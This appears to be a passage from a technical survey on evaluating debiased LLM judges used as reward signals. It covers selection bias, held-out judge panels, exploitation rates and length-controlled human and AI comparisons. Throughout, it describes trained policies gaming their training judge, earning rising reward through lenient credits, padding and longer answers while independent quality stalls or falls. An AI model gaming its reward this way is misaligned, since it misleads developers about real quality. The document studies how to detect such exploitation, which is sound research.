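Noise in a judge's scores can make a gain look larger than it is, even if the judge has no systematic bias. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting the highest-scoring answer (best-of-16) would therefore show an average gain of 0.53 points, although that answer is no better than the rest. If debiasing increased the noise to 0.4 points, the measured gain would rise to 0.71, and the debiased judge would seem to have selected better answers. The same overstatement occurs when a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score and reports that score.

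The remedy is to choose the answer with one set of scores and report its score from another. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how to do this when a judge has scored every answer K times. With three scores per answer, the developer chooses the answer with the highest average on the first two scores and records its third. The developer then repeats this with each of the other scores held out and averages the three results to get an estimate free of selection bias.

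The estimate applies to an answer chosen with two scores, not three. Shah and Li prove that when an answer is chosen using K scores, no method can give an unbiased estimate from those K scores alone. To evaluate the choice without bias, the developer has to score the chosen answer once more.

Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. If the noise has variance σ² and the developer chooses with all but one of the K scores, the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K. If some bias is acceptable, the error shrinks in proportion to σ²/K. With 100 scores per answer, these are σ²/10 and σ²/100, ignoring constant factors. The slower rate applies only when the number of scores used for choosing grows with K. If that number stays fixed and the scores are bounded, the unbiased estimate's error also shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

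A version that takes little compute works well in practice. Shah and Li simulated eight answers with true scores between 0.2 and 0.8, added noise of 0.6, and chose the winner by a single score.

| Method | Typical error, K = 4 | Scores needed | Typical error, K = 8 | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score used for choosing, averaged over K rounds of scoring | 0.845 | 32 | 0.831 | 64 |
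| Score only the winner again, K − 1 times | 0.379 | 11 | 0.271 | 15 |
| Score every answer K times and rotate | 0.240 | 32 | 0.138 | 64 |

The error from reusing the score was larger than the range of true scores. Doubling the number of rounds hardly reduced it, because averaging doesn't remove the upward bias. Rotation was the most accurate method for a given set of answers. But when both methods had the same scoring budget, spread over many prompts, scoring only the winner again gave about 20% less variance than rotation.

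All of this assumes that repeated scores of the same answer have independent errors. In another simulation, a correlation of 0.4 between those errors left an upward bias of 0.135 points, and a correlation of 0.8 left 0.236. If a judge always gives the same answer the same score, rescoring adds no new information. Rescoring also doesn't remove a systematic preference. A judge that overrates a confident tone will do so every time, so the corrected estimate still includes all of ΔB when the evaluator is the training judge.

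### What the training judge can still show

Scoring the trained policy with the training judge is still useful. The judge is already running, so this takes little extra work, and it applies the same standard to every checkpoint. A developer also needs its score to calculate the gap with another evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this comparison every 20 training steps.

The training judge can also provide convincing evidence that training failed. Training directly optimizes this judge's score, so few evaluators are likely to favor the policy more. If the debiased policy still doesn't score higher than the starting policy on new prompts, ΔQ + ΔB is about zero, and there is probably little improvement or exploitation to find. An increase is much weaker evidence of success, because the score would rise by the same 0.80 points whether the gain came entirely from quality or entirely from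 tone.

A flat score from the training judge doesn't always mean that the answers stayed the same. Lower quality could reduce the score by 0.3 points while exploitation adds 0.3, or training could change features that the judge ignores. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is close to zero, the policy has hardly changed and the flat score is believable. If it is large, the answers have changed in ways that the score doesn't reveal, and the developer needs other measurements to find out how.

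## Scoring the policy with held-out judges from other model families

A *held-out judge* supplies no reward during training, so the policy cannot adapt to its mistakes. A single held-out judge may still share the training judge's biases, so developers often use a *panel* of several judges from different companies. If the policy's scores rise much more under the training judge than under the panel, part of that gain may come from exploiting the training judge.

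### Setting up the panel

The panel's models should have had no part in training the policy. A model that wrote the rubric or labeled the preference pairs has influenced what the policy learned, even if it never scored an answer during training.

Each judge on a panel also has to be accurate enough to be worth including. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a panel of three judges on 80 chatbot conversations with reference labels. The panel's majority vote matched the reference label 57.1% of the time, while its best member, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 60.4% alone. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.0% and 19.4%.

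The developer can measure accuracy by having each judge grade answers that people have already graded. If most answers fail a criterion, a judge that rejects everything will look accurate, so *macro-F1* is a better measure. For each verdict (pass or fail), F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of answers deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Some of the graded answers should come from trained policies, since a judge may do well on ordinary answers and badly on the kind that training produces.

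The prompts should also resemble the developer's own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets with known labels and found that no judge was the most accurate on all of them. Verbosity bias, measured by adding harmless padding to answers, ranged from 0.547 for the smallest judge to about 0.13 for the best ones. A held-out judge can therefore have its own length bias, so a developer testing a length correction should run this padding check on every panel member.

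Every judge then scores the same saved answers from the starting policy and from each checkpoint. If the policy generated new answers for each judge, a difference in scores could come from either the answers or the judges.

The judge's version has to stay fixed too, because a new version can score the same answers differently. Newer versions are not reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model and found no significant change in accuracy from one to the next. The releases changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the latest release was at the top of that range. If a company withdraws a judge during a study, the developer should rescore all the saved answers with the replacement, including those from the starting policy.

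Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how often the software fails to read a judge's verdict. In one of their experiments, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A. If the trained policy's answer were always answer A, such failures would look like improvement.

Judges may also use their scales differently. A judge that rarely scores below 8 out of 10 will show only small gains, however much the policy improves. Giving all judges the same list of yes-or-no criteria reduces this problem. If the judges use another kind of score, the developer can divide each judge's gain by the standard deviation of its scores for the starting policy.

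### Averages, majorities and unanimous votes

In the last section's example, true quality rose by 0.2 points and exploitation added 0.6 points to the training judge's score. Suppose three panel judges have 90%, 10% and 20% of the training judge's bias. Their scores rise by 0.74, 0.26 and 0.32, for an average of 0.44. Most of the error in that average comes from the first judge. The median, 0.32, is closer to the true gain of 0.2 because one badly biased judge has less influence on it.

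With yes-or-no criteria, the developer also has to decide how many judges must accept a criterion before it counts as met. The table shows an invented case in which three judges each err independently on 10% of criteria. In the last column, the share of criteria that the answers really meet has risen by 20 percentage points.

| Rule | Unmet criteria credited | Met criteria missed | Reported gain (points) |
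|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three votes | 10% | 10% | 16.0 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 18.9 |
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 27.1% | 14.6 |
| One acceptance is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% | 14.6 |

The majority rule gives the best estimate of the gain here. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates undeserved credit, but it misses more than a quarter of the criteria that the answers meet. Unanimity is more useful for showing that the training judge was wrong. If a credit counts as wrong only when all three judges reject it, the panel will rarely mark a correct credit as wrong, though it will miss 27.1% of the incorrect ones.

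These differences depend on the judges making independent errors. If all three judges made the same mistakes, every rule would give the results in the first row. Real panels fall between these extremes because their members share some errors. Repeated votes from a single judge add even less. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on one dataset rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

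### Following exploitation with a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed study of this kind in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical or science questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. Two runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same.

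The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, it graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject, using the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge. The panel wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI made GPT-5.4 as well as both training judges.

The researchers wanted to know how many of the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy were satisfied only in the training judge's view. Their measure is

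**exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N**

where the sums run over all criteria and questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 5. All three panel judges reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 50%.

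| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

Under the weak judge, the policy improved at first, but then the panel's score stalled while the training reward kept rising. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

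The high starting rates are weak evidence of exploitation, because GPT-4o-mini was already too lenient before training. It credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria against the panel's majority. The increase during training is better evidence, but the rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise simply because genuine improvements become rarer. The widening gap between the training reward and the panel's score makes exploitation the more likely explanation.

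The pattern also held for larger policies. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but a similar share of their new credits was wrong.

Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and used GPT-5.4 to describe the causes. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the training judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A correction for length would not directly address any of these causes.

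### How far to trust this panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion labels per subject. The panel was somewhat more accurate than the weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medical answers and 74.5 on science answers.

The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members, so some of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may have been correct. Unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" labels no better than single judges' verdicts did, with scores of 80.5 and 80.3, so the panel's members probably share errors. This weakens the researchers' argument that their exploitation rates are lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. The check also used different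 rubrics and graded answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

HealthBench provides some outside support. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 of its prompts. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. (The paper says that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but its published scores give 19%.)

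The researchers also propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate each answer's average log-probability per token under the policy, with and without the rubric. The gap is the value without the rubric minus the value with it. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it.

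Within each run, this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two smooth curves can easily correlate this well, so the timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. The gap is therefore a useful signal for when to stop training, and it takes little compute. But using it assumes the rubric is the right goal, so it cannot detect a flaw in the rubric.

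Each configuration had only one training run, and the paper's intervals cover variation between test questions but not between seeds. The rise under the weak judge is less likely to be due to chance because the results were similar across two subjects and three policy sizes.

### When the rubric is the problem

As mentioned in the last section, Mahmoud and colleagues got opposite verdicts from judges with and without the rubric. Those verdicts come from the medical run with the strong judge, where a three-model panel compared the starting policy's answers with the final policy's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

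The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting policy | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

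Changing the judge's model family did not change the direction of the result. Each of the three judges, used alone without the rubric, preferred the starting policy on 68 to 73% of prompts. A stronger training judge reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in the medical runs and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science runs, but did not eliminate it.

The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either, because the judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may explain some of the preference for the starting policy. The conflict was also smaller on HealthBench, where rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

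A developer should therefore run the panel both with and without the training rubric. If the two results conflict, AI judges alone can't determine which is right. If the rubric rewards every extra fact, correcting the judge's length bias may still leave the policy with an incentive to write long answers, and a panel using the same rubric will score those answers highly.

### Smaller checks with held-out judges

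Rao and Callison-Burch trained a Qwen3-4B policy on rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the starting and trained policies, the gain was 0.023, and the data were compatible with no gain.

The smaller gain under the second judge could reflect exploitation of the first judge, or it could reflect the new answers the policies wrote for the second. Luck probably inflated the first figure, because it came from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on the same 81 prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their check cannot isolate the judge's effect. Scoring both sets of answers with both judges would have separated the judge's effect from that of the new answers.

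In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with two held-out judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They had trained Qwen3-4B-Base on scores from GPT-5.4, using a method that also teaches the policy to predict those scores. The table shows the gain in quality over the starting policy on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the published averages.

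| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +0.060 | +0.024 | +0.036 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.004 | +0.023 | +0.015 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.027 |
| WildBench | +0.007 | +0.023 | +0.016 |

On HelpSteer2, scores from the training judge, GPT-5.4, showed the largest gain of any judge, which is what we would expect if the policy had exploited it. On the other three benchmarks, its scores showed the smallest gain. Exploitation can't explain that, so the judges must differ in some other way, such as how finely they distinguish good answers. That difference could also explain the HelpSteer2 gap. With one training run per method and no human ratings, the study can't determine whether the policy exploited the training judge.

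Neither of these studies tested a debiasing method, nor did Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a weak judge with a strong one. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, with a method for controlling length. The method first calculates each answer's advantage from the quality score alone. Among answers with a positive advantage, it then adds a bonus to those that are shorter than average. The bonus therefore doesn't reward bad answers for being short or penalize good ones for being long. The judge's bias stays in the quality score, so the bonus offsets a length bias without removing it.

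The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a Skywork reward model and used GPT-4.1 to judge its responses to Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and creative writing prompts. They also tested it on IFBench, which measures instruction following.

| Policy | IFBench | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
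| Trained on quality alone | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| Trained with length control | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |

The length-controlled policy wrote answers 32% shorter than those of the policy trained on quality alone, with almost the same average score. Length control also preserved nearly all of the gain when a Qwen3.5 model replaced the reward model as training judge, with or without a rubric, so the result is less likely to depend on one judge's quirks. Results for the trained policies are averages over three seeds.

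But GPT-4.1 was the only AI judge in this evaluation, and it may share biases with the training judges. After training, scores rose on the two benchmarks it judged but fell on IFBench. The contrast was larger for a second policy, GLM-4.7-Flash. Training on quality alone raised its score on difficult prompts from 28.3 to 60.2 but lowered its IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1. The IFBench drop may instead reflect a Skywork reward that puts little weight on following exact instructions, since Qwen3-4B's IFBench score rose when the Qwen3.5 judge supplied the reward. Even so, an average over the three benchmarks hides the drop.

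### Reading agreement and disagreement

To evaluate a debiasing method, the developer should have the original judge, the debiased judge and the panel each score the answers from both the uncorrected run and the debiased run. In this invented example, all the judges use the same scale.

| Run | Gain under the original judge | Gain under the debiased judge | Gain under the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
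| Uncorrected | +0.80 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Debiased | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.28 |

Each training judge strongly favors the policy trained on its scores. The correction improved the gain by 0.40 points by the debiased judge's scores, but by only 0.03 by the panel's. Comparing each run only under its own training judge would be even more misleading, because the debiased run would appear to gain less (0.70 against 0.80).

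The missing 0.37 points could come from a new exploit or from real improvements that the panel's scores don't reflect. How the gap develops during training can help distinguish the two. If it opens late, when the panel's score has stalled or started to fall, exploitation is more likely. If it grows in proportion to the panel's gain, the judges may differ in how much their scores rise for better answers. If the panel's score is flat throughout, a run on a trusted reward, like Wang's, can show whether the training recipe works at all.

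Similar gains under the training judge and the panel may reflect shared errors, so people should check some of the credits that every judge accepted as well as the disputed ones. Suppose the training judge gives 1,000 new credits and the panel rejects 100 of them. Experts check a sample of each group and find that 80% of the rejected credits and 15% of the 900 accepted credits are wrong. The panel therefore caught about 80 wrong credits and missed about 135.

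## Human ratings at matched length

A developer may want human raters to make the final judgment on a debiased policy, since they are usually the most trusted evaluators available. But people also tend to favor longer answers, so a policy that has only learned to write more can win a human comparison. The developer therefore has to separate the effect of length on the ratings from the effects of training's other changes.

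### Why plain human preference is not enough

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs in the data used in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), and in 58% in the data Zhao and colleagues used. Longer answers are often better, so these figures don't measure bias alone.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) came closer to measuring it. People edited existing summaries to improve them, and other people compared the edited versions with the originals. Raters preferred the edited summary 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original, but only 76.2% of the time when it was shorter. For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the rates were 89.2% and 66.0%, so its gap was almost twice as wide. Some of the raters' gap may be justified, because adding a missing point may improve a summary more than cutting a sentence does.

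The debiased policy usually writes shorter answers than the uncorrected one. Raters' preference for longer answers may therefore lead them to favor the uncorrected policy, even if its extra text is padding.

### Pairing answers of similar length

The most direct remedy is to show raters only pairs of answers of similar length. The developer draws several answers to each prompt from both policies and pairs one from each policy when their lengths differ by no more than about 10%. Raters choose the better answer in each pair, with the two answers shown in random order and without knowing which policy produced which. The developer should also report how many prompts yielded no pair.

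In the worked example, the uncorrected policy's responses average 272 tokens and the debiased policy's average 236, both with a standard deviation of 60. If the lengths are independent, only about 17% of random pairs differ by 20 tokens or less, so finding 780 matched pairs takes about 4,600 random pairs. The extra pairs add little to the cost because people rate only the matched ones.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) avoided the shortage of matches by preparing reference answers in advance. GPT-4 answered each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. Each test answer was then compared with the reference from its own range. GPT-4 also wrote the test answers, each under one of three instructions. The raters were 25 people from the tech industry who knew language models well.

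| Instruction for the test answers | Human win rate against the usual reference | Human win rate against a reference in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching length moved all three results about halfway to 50%, so for these answers, length and the detail that came with it accounted for about half of the raters' preference. The results for Llama 3 and Qwen answers changed less, by under 6 points in every case.

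The wide length ranges limit how closely the method can match answers to references. References in the lowest range average 146 words, so a 60-word answer would still be compared with a reference that is, on average, more than twice as long. This may partly explain why concise answers kept losing.

Hu and colleagues also tested how length matching changes the measured benefit of training, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. Training with DPO, which learns from ranked pairs, raised the win rates of three TÜLU 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the usual reference. Against length-matched references, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so length accounted for some of the improvement but less than half.

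### Adjusting for length with a regression

If few answers match in length, the developer can keep all the pairs and estimate what raters would have preferred at equal length. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a logistic regression that predicted the probability that a person would prefer one summary to another, based on which policies wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, which means equal lengths, to get the adjusted preference. The adjustment reduced the lead of the policies trained on human feedback, but people still preferred their summaries to the reference summaries in the dataset.

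Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a simpler version. They trained two policies from the same starting policy to summarize Reddit posts, one on human preferences and the other on an AI model's preferences. The summaries that raters saw averaged 164 characters for the policy trained on AI preferences, 161 for the one trained on human preferences, and 132 for the starting policy. For each pair of policies, A and B, the adjustment has three steps:

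1. For each post, divide the length of A's summary by the length of B's to get a ratio r.
2. Fit a logistic regression in which the log-odds that raters prefer A are a + b·r.
3. Set r to 1 and calculate the predicted win rate, 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)).

Lee and colleagues applied the same adjustment to a task in which the policies had to be helpful in conversation.

| Comparison | Summaries: raw → adjusted | Helpful dialogue: raw → adjusted |
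|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI preferences, against the starting policy | 71% → 59% | 63% → 61% |
| Trained on human preferences, against the starting policy | 73% → 61% | 64% → 61% |
| Trained on AI preferences, against trained on human preferences | 50% → 47% | 52% → 50% |

Correcting for length removed more than half of each trained policy's lead over the starting policy on summaries. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of training produced a meaningful improvement after the correction.

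The published averages give a rough estimate of b. In the first comparison, the win rate falls from 71% to 59% (0.53 in log-odds) as the length ratio falls from 164/132 to 1 (a drop of 0.24). This puts b at about 2.2, so a summary 10% longer than its rival would win about 64% of the time instead of 59%. In the worked example, the uncorrected policy's answers are about 15% longer than the debiased policy's. If raters favored length as strongly there, the uncorrected policy would win about 58% of comparisons even if the answers were equally good.

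Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment is only as good as the fitted relation between length and preference. One weakness is that the fit uses the plain length ratio. Ratios of 2 and ½ describe the same difference in opposite directions, but average 1.25 instead of 1. Using the logarithm of the ratio would avoid this.

The effect of length can also differ between policies. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. A policy trained on human feedback averaged 5.25 at 175 characters, and the supervised baseline averaged 4.41 at 127 characters, a gap of 0.84 points. Each additional 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for the trained policy but only 0.38 for the baseline. Adjusting the trained policy's rating to 127 characters reduces the gap to 0.42, while adjusting the baseline's to 175 reduces it only to 0.66. A regression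 with a single length effect for both policies would hide this difference, so the developer should fit a separate length effect for each policy and report both adjusted gaps.

### The length-controlled win rate

The same idea can correct an AI judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers to 805 prompts. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

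**log-odds that the judge prefers the model = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ**

The first term is the overall difference between the model m and the baseline b that wrote the references. The second is the effect of length, where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from further text. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

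To get the length-controlled win rate, the developer removes the second term, calculates the win probability for each prompt, and averages the results. In an invented example where the first term is 0.2, the last is zero, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the references, the judge prefers the model 69% of the time, and the corrected win rate is 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. One GPT-4 model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the request, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. They also compared the benchmark's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on visitors' votes between two anonymous models' answers. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

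That rise had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. The Arena votes had no correction for length either, so the result suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than the visitors did, not that the corrected rate is free of bias. A metric that ranks 38 very different models well may also fail to distinguish two training runs that began from the same policy.

Human ratings at matched length are a more direct check. For the detailed, relevant and logical answers, Hu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 49.4%, but people preferred these answers to references of matched length 58.9% of the time. The references differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer who saw only the length-controlled win rate would have found no improvement.

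The formula also corrects an AI judge only for length, so the first term still includes any gain from exploiting another bias, such as a preference for a confident tone. Zhao and colleagues' result has this weakness because they used the length-controlled win rate as a key measure of quality for their debiased reward model.

### Asking both policies for the same length

The developer can also add a target length to every prompt, such as "answer in about 200 words", and have raters compare both policies' answers to the same prompts. The developer regenerates any answer that misses the target by more than 10%. Using two targets helps, one near the starting policy's usual length and one near the uncorrected policy's. Cutting finished answers to the target length is not a substitute, because it may remove their conclusions.

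Asking each policy to write to a target length keeps every prompt in the comparison and doesn't depend on a fitted curve. But users mostly see what the policies write by default, which this method doesn't measure. A policy may also be worse at following length instructions than at answering, so the developer should report how often each policy missed the target.

Lee and colleagues suggest the more thorough approach of training all the policies with an additional loss that encourages similar lengths. For a debiasing evaluation, however, this would change the policies under study.

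Another option is to change the raters' instructions instead of the answers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked raters to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length and to choose the summary that used its budget better. The researchers found that length then had no significant effect on the ratings, so they didn't have to adjust for it. This works when the task sets the length. In open-ended chat, choosing a sensible length is part of the task, and a rater who follows the budget rule can't penalize a policy for writing 400 words in answer to a yes-or-no question.

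### Plotting quality against length

Chen and colleagues compared whole training methods instead of single policies. Their debiasing method, ODIN, trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, so that the sum of the two predicts human preferences. One penalty pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's towards one. Another keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. Only the quality output is then used as the reward. Its correlation with length was −0.03, and it predicted preferences almost as well as an ordinary reward model (69.2% against 70.1%).

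To evaluate ODIN, they trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, varying settings such as the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's, and the researchers calculated

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the score is 70, although the win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win. They then plotted each policy's score against its average length. For each method, the policies that no other policy beats on both score and brevity form a *Pareto front*, and the better method has the higher front.

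ODIN's front was higher at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary reward model had more computing time and extra techniques, including a length penalty. The starting policy averaged 220 tokens.

Eight college students compared answers from the two methods' best policies at three average lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. Each comparison covered 60 prompts, and every pair of answers received at least three ratings. The students preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, by a larger margin at the longer lengths.

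This is good evidence in ODIN's favor, but the policies were matched only on average length. Two policies that both average 238 tokens can still write very different amounts for the same prompt. The students were also told in the rating guide to value brevity, which may have led them to favor unpadded answers more than ordinary users would. Very few other debiasing studies seem to have had people compare the trained policies at similar lengths.

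### Length is itself a result of training

The main objection to all these comparisons is that training changes response length, so adjusting for length removes part of what the training did, including any useful detail it added. Adjusting for a patient's age in a drug trial doesn't have this problem, because the drug can't affect age.

Suppose people compare a trained policy with the starting policy on 100 prompts, half of them requests for a simple fact and half requests for an explanation.

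| | Simple facts | Explanations | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, starting policy → trained policy | 50 → 50 tokens | 200 → 280 tokens | 125 → 165 tokens |
| Trained policy's win rate | 50% | 80% | 65% |

If every answer is close to these averages, pairs of equal length come only from the simple questions, where the trained policy's answers did not get longer. The matched win rate is therefore 50%, and the policy appears not to have improved. A regression also gives 50%, because the win rate is 50% wherever the length ratio is 1.

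That conclusion would be right if the extra 80 tokens were padding that raters mistook for detail, but wrong if they contained steps that the starting policy had left out. The raw and adjusted results are the same either way. Asking both policies for 280-token explanations can help distinguish the two cases.

| What the training changed | Raw | Adjusted | Same length on request |
|---|---|---|---|
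| The policy chooses better details | 65% | 50% | 60% |
| The policy adds useful details that the starting policy also gives when asked for more | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| The policy adds padding | 65% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, the trained policy still wins when both responses are the same length, so its content has improved. The three results aren't enough to tell the second case from the third. Someone also has to check whether the additional sentences are correct and relevant, for example by counting distinct claims and verifying a sample.

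When lengths vary more within each prompt, matching creates a subtler problem by showing raters unusual answers from both policies. In the worked example, matched pairs average about 254 tokens, which is long for the debiased policy and short for the uncorrected one.

Together, the three results are most useful for diagnosing problems with a correction. If the debiased policy loses to the uncorrected one in the raw comparison but wins when both write the same amount, its content is better but its default answers may be too short. A weaker length correction is then worth trying. If it loses all three comparisons, the correction has probably harmed more than answer length. If it wins all three, its advantage with these raters doesn't depend on longer answers.

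### How many ratings are needed

The sample sizes below are calculations from standard formulas, not published results. They assume one rating per pair and no ties. To distinguish a true win rate of 55% from 50% with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ **780 comparisons**

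If the developer instead compares the debiased and uncorrected policies separately with a third policy, and their win rates are 55% and 50%, the developer needs about 1,560 comparisons for each policy. The total is about 3,120, four times as many as a direct comparison requires, because both win rates are uncertain and their errors add up.

A regression also needs more data, since it estimates the effect of length along with the win rate. In the worked example, an adjusted comparison of the debiased and uncorrected policies needs roughly 920 ratings to be as precise as 780 length-matched ratings. Comparing the uncorrected policy with the starting policy needs about 1,340, because their lengths overlap less.

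Each of ODIN's human tests used 60 prompts. By the first formula, 60 comparisons are enough only if the true win rate is about 68% or higher. Rating the same pair several times helps less than rating new pairs. If ratings of the same pair correlate at 0.4, then 780 ratings, three for each of 260 pairs, give only as much information as about 430 pairs rated once each.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

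AI verdicts cost much less than human ones, and *prediction-powered inference* is a way to use both. An AI judge compares thousands of pairs, and people rate a small random sample that the judge also rates. If a verdict is 1 when it favors the debiased policy and 0 otherwise, the estimated human win rate is

**average AI verdict on the large set + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the small set**

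Suppose the AI judge prefers the debiased policy in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and people prefer it in 54%. The judge therefore overestimates how often people prefer the debiased policy by about 7 points, and subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

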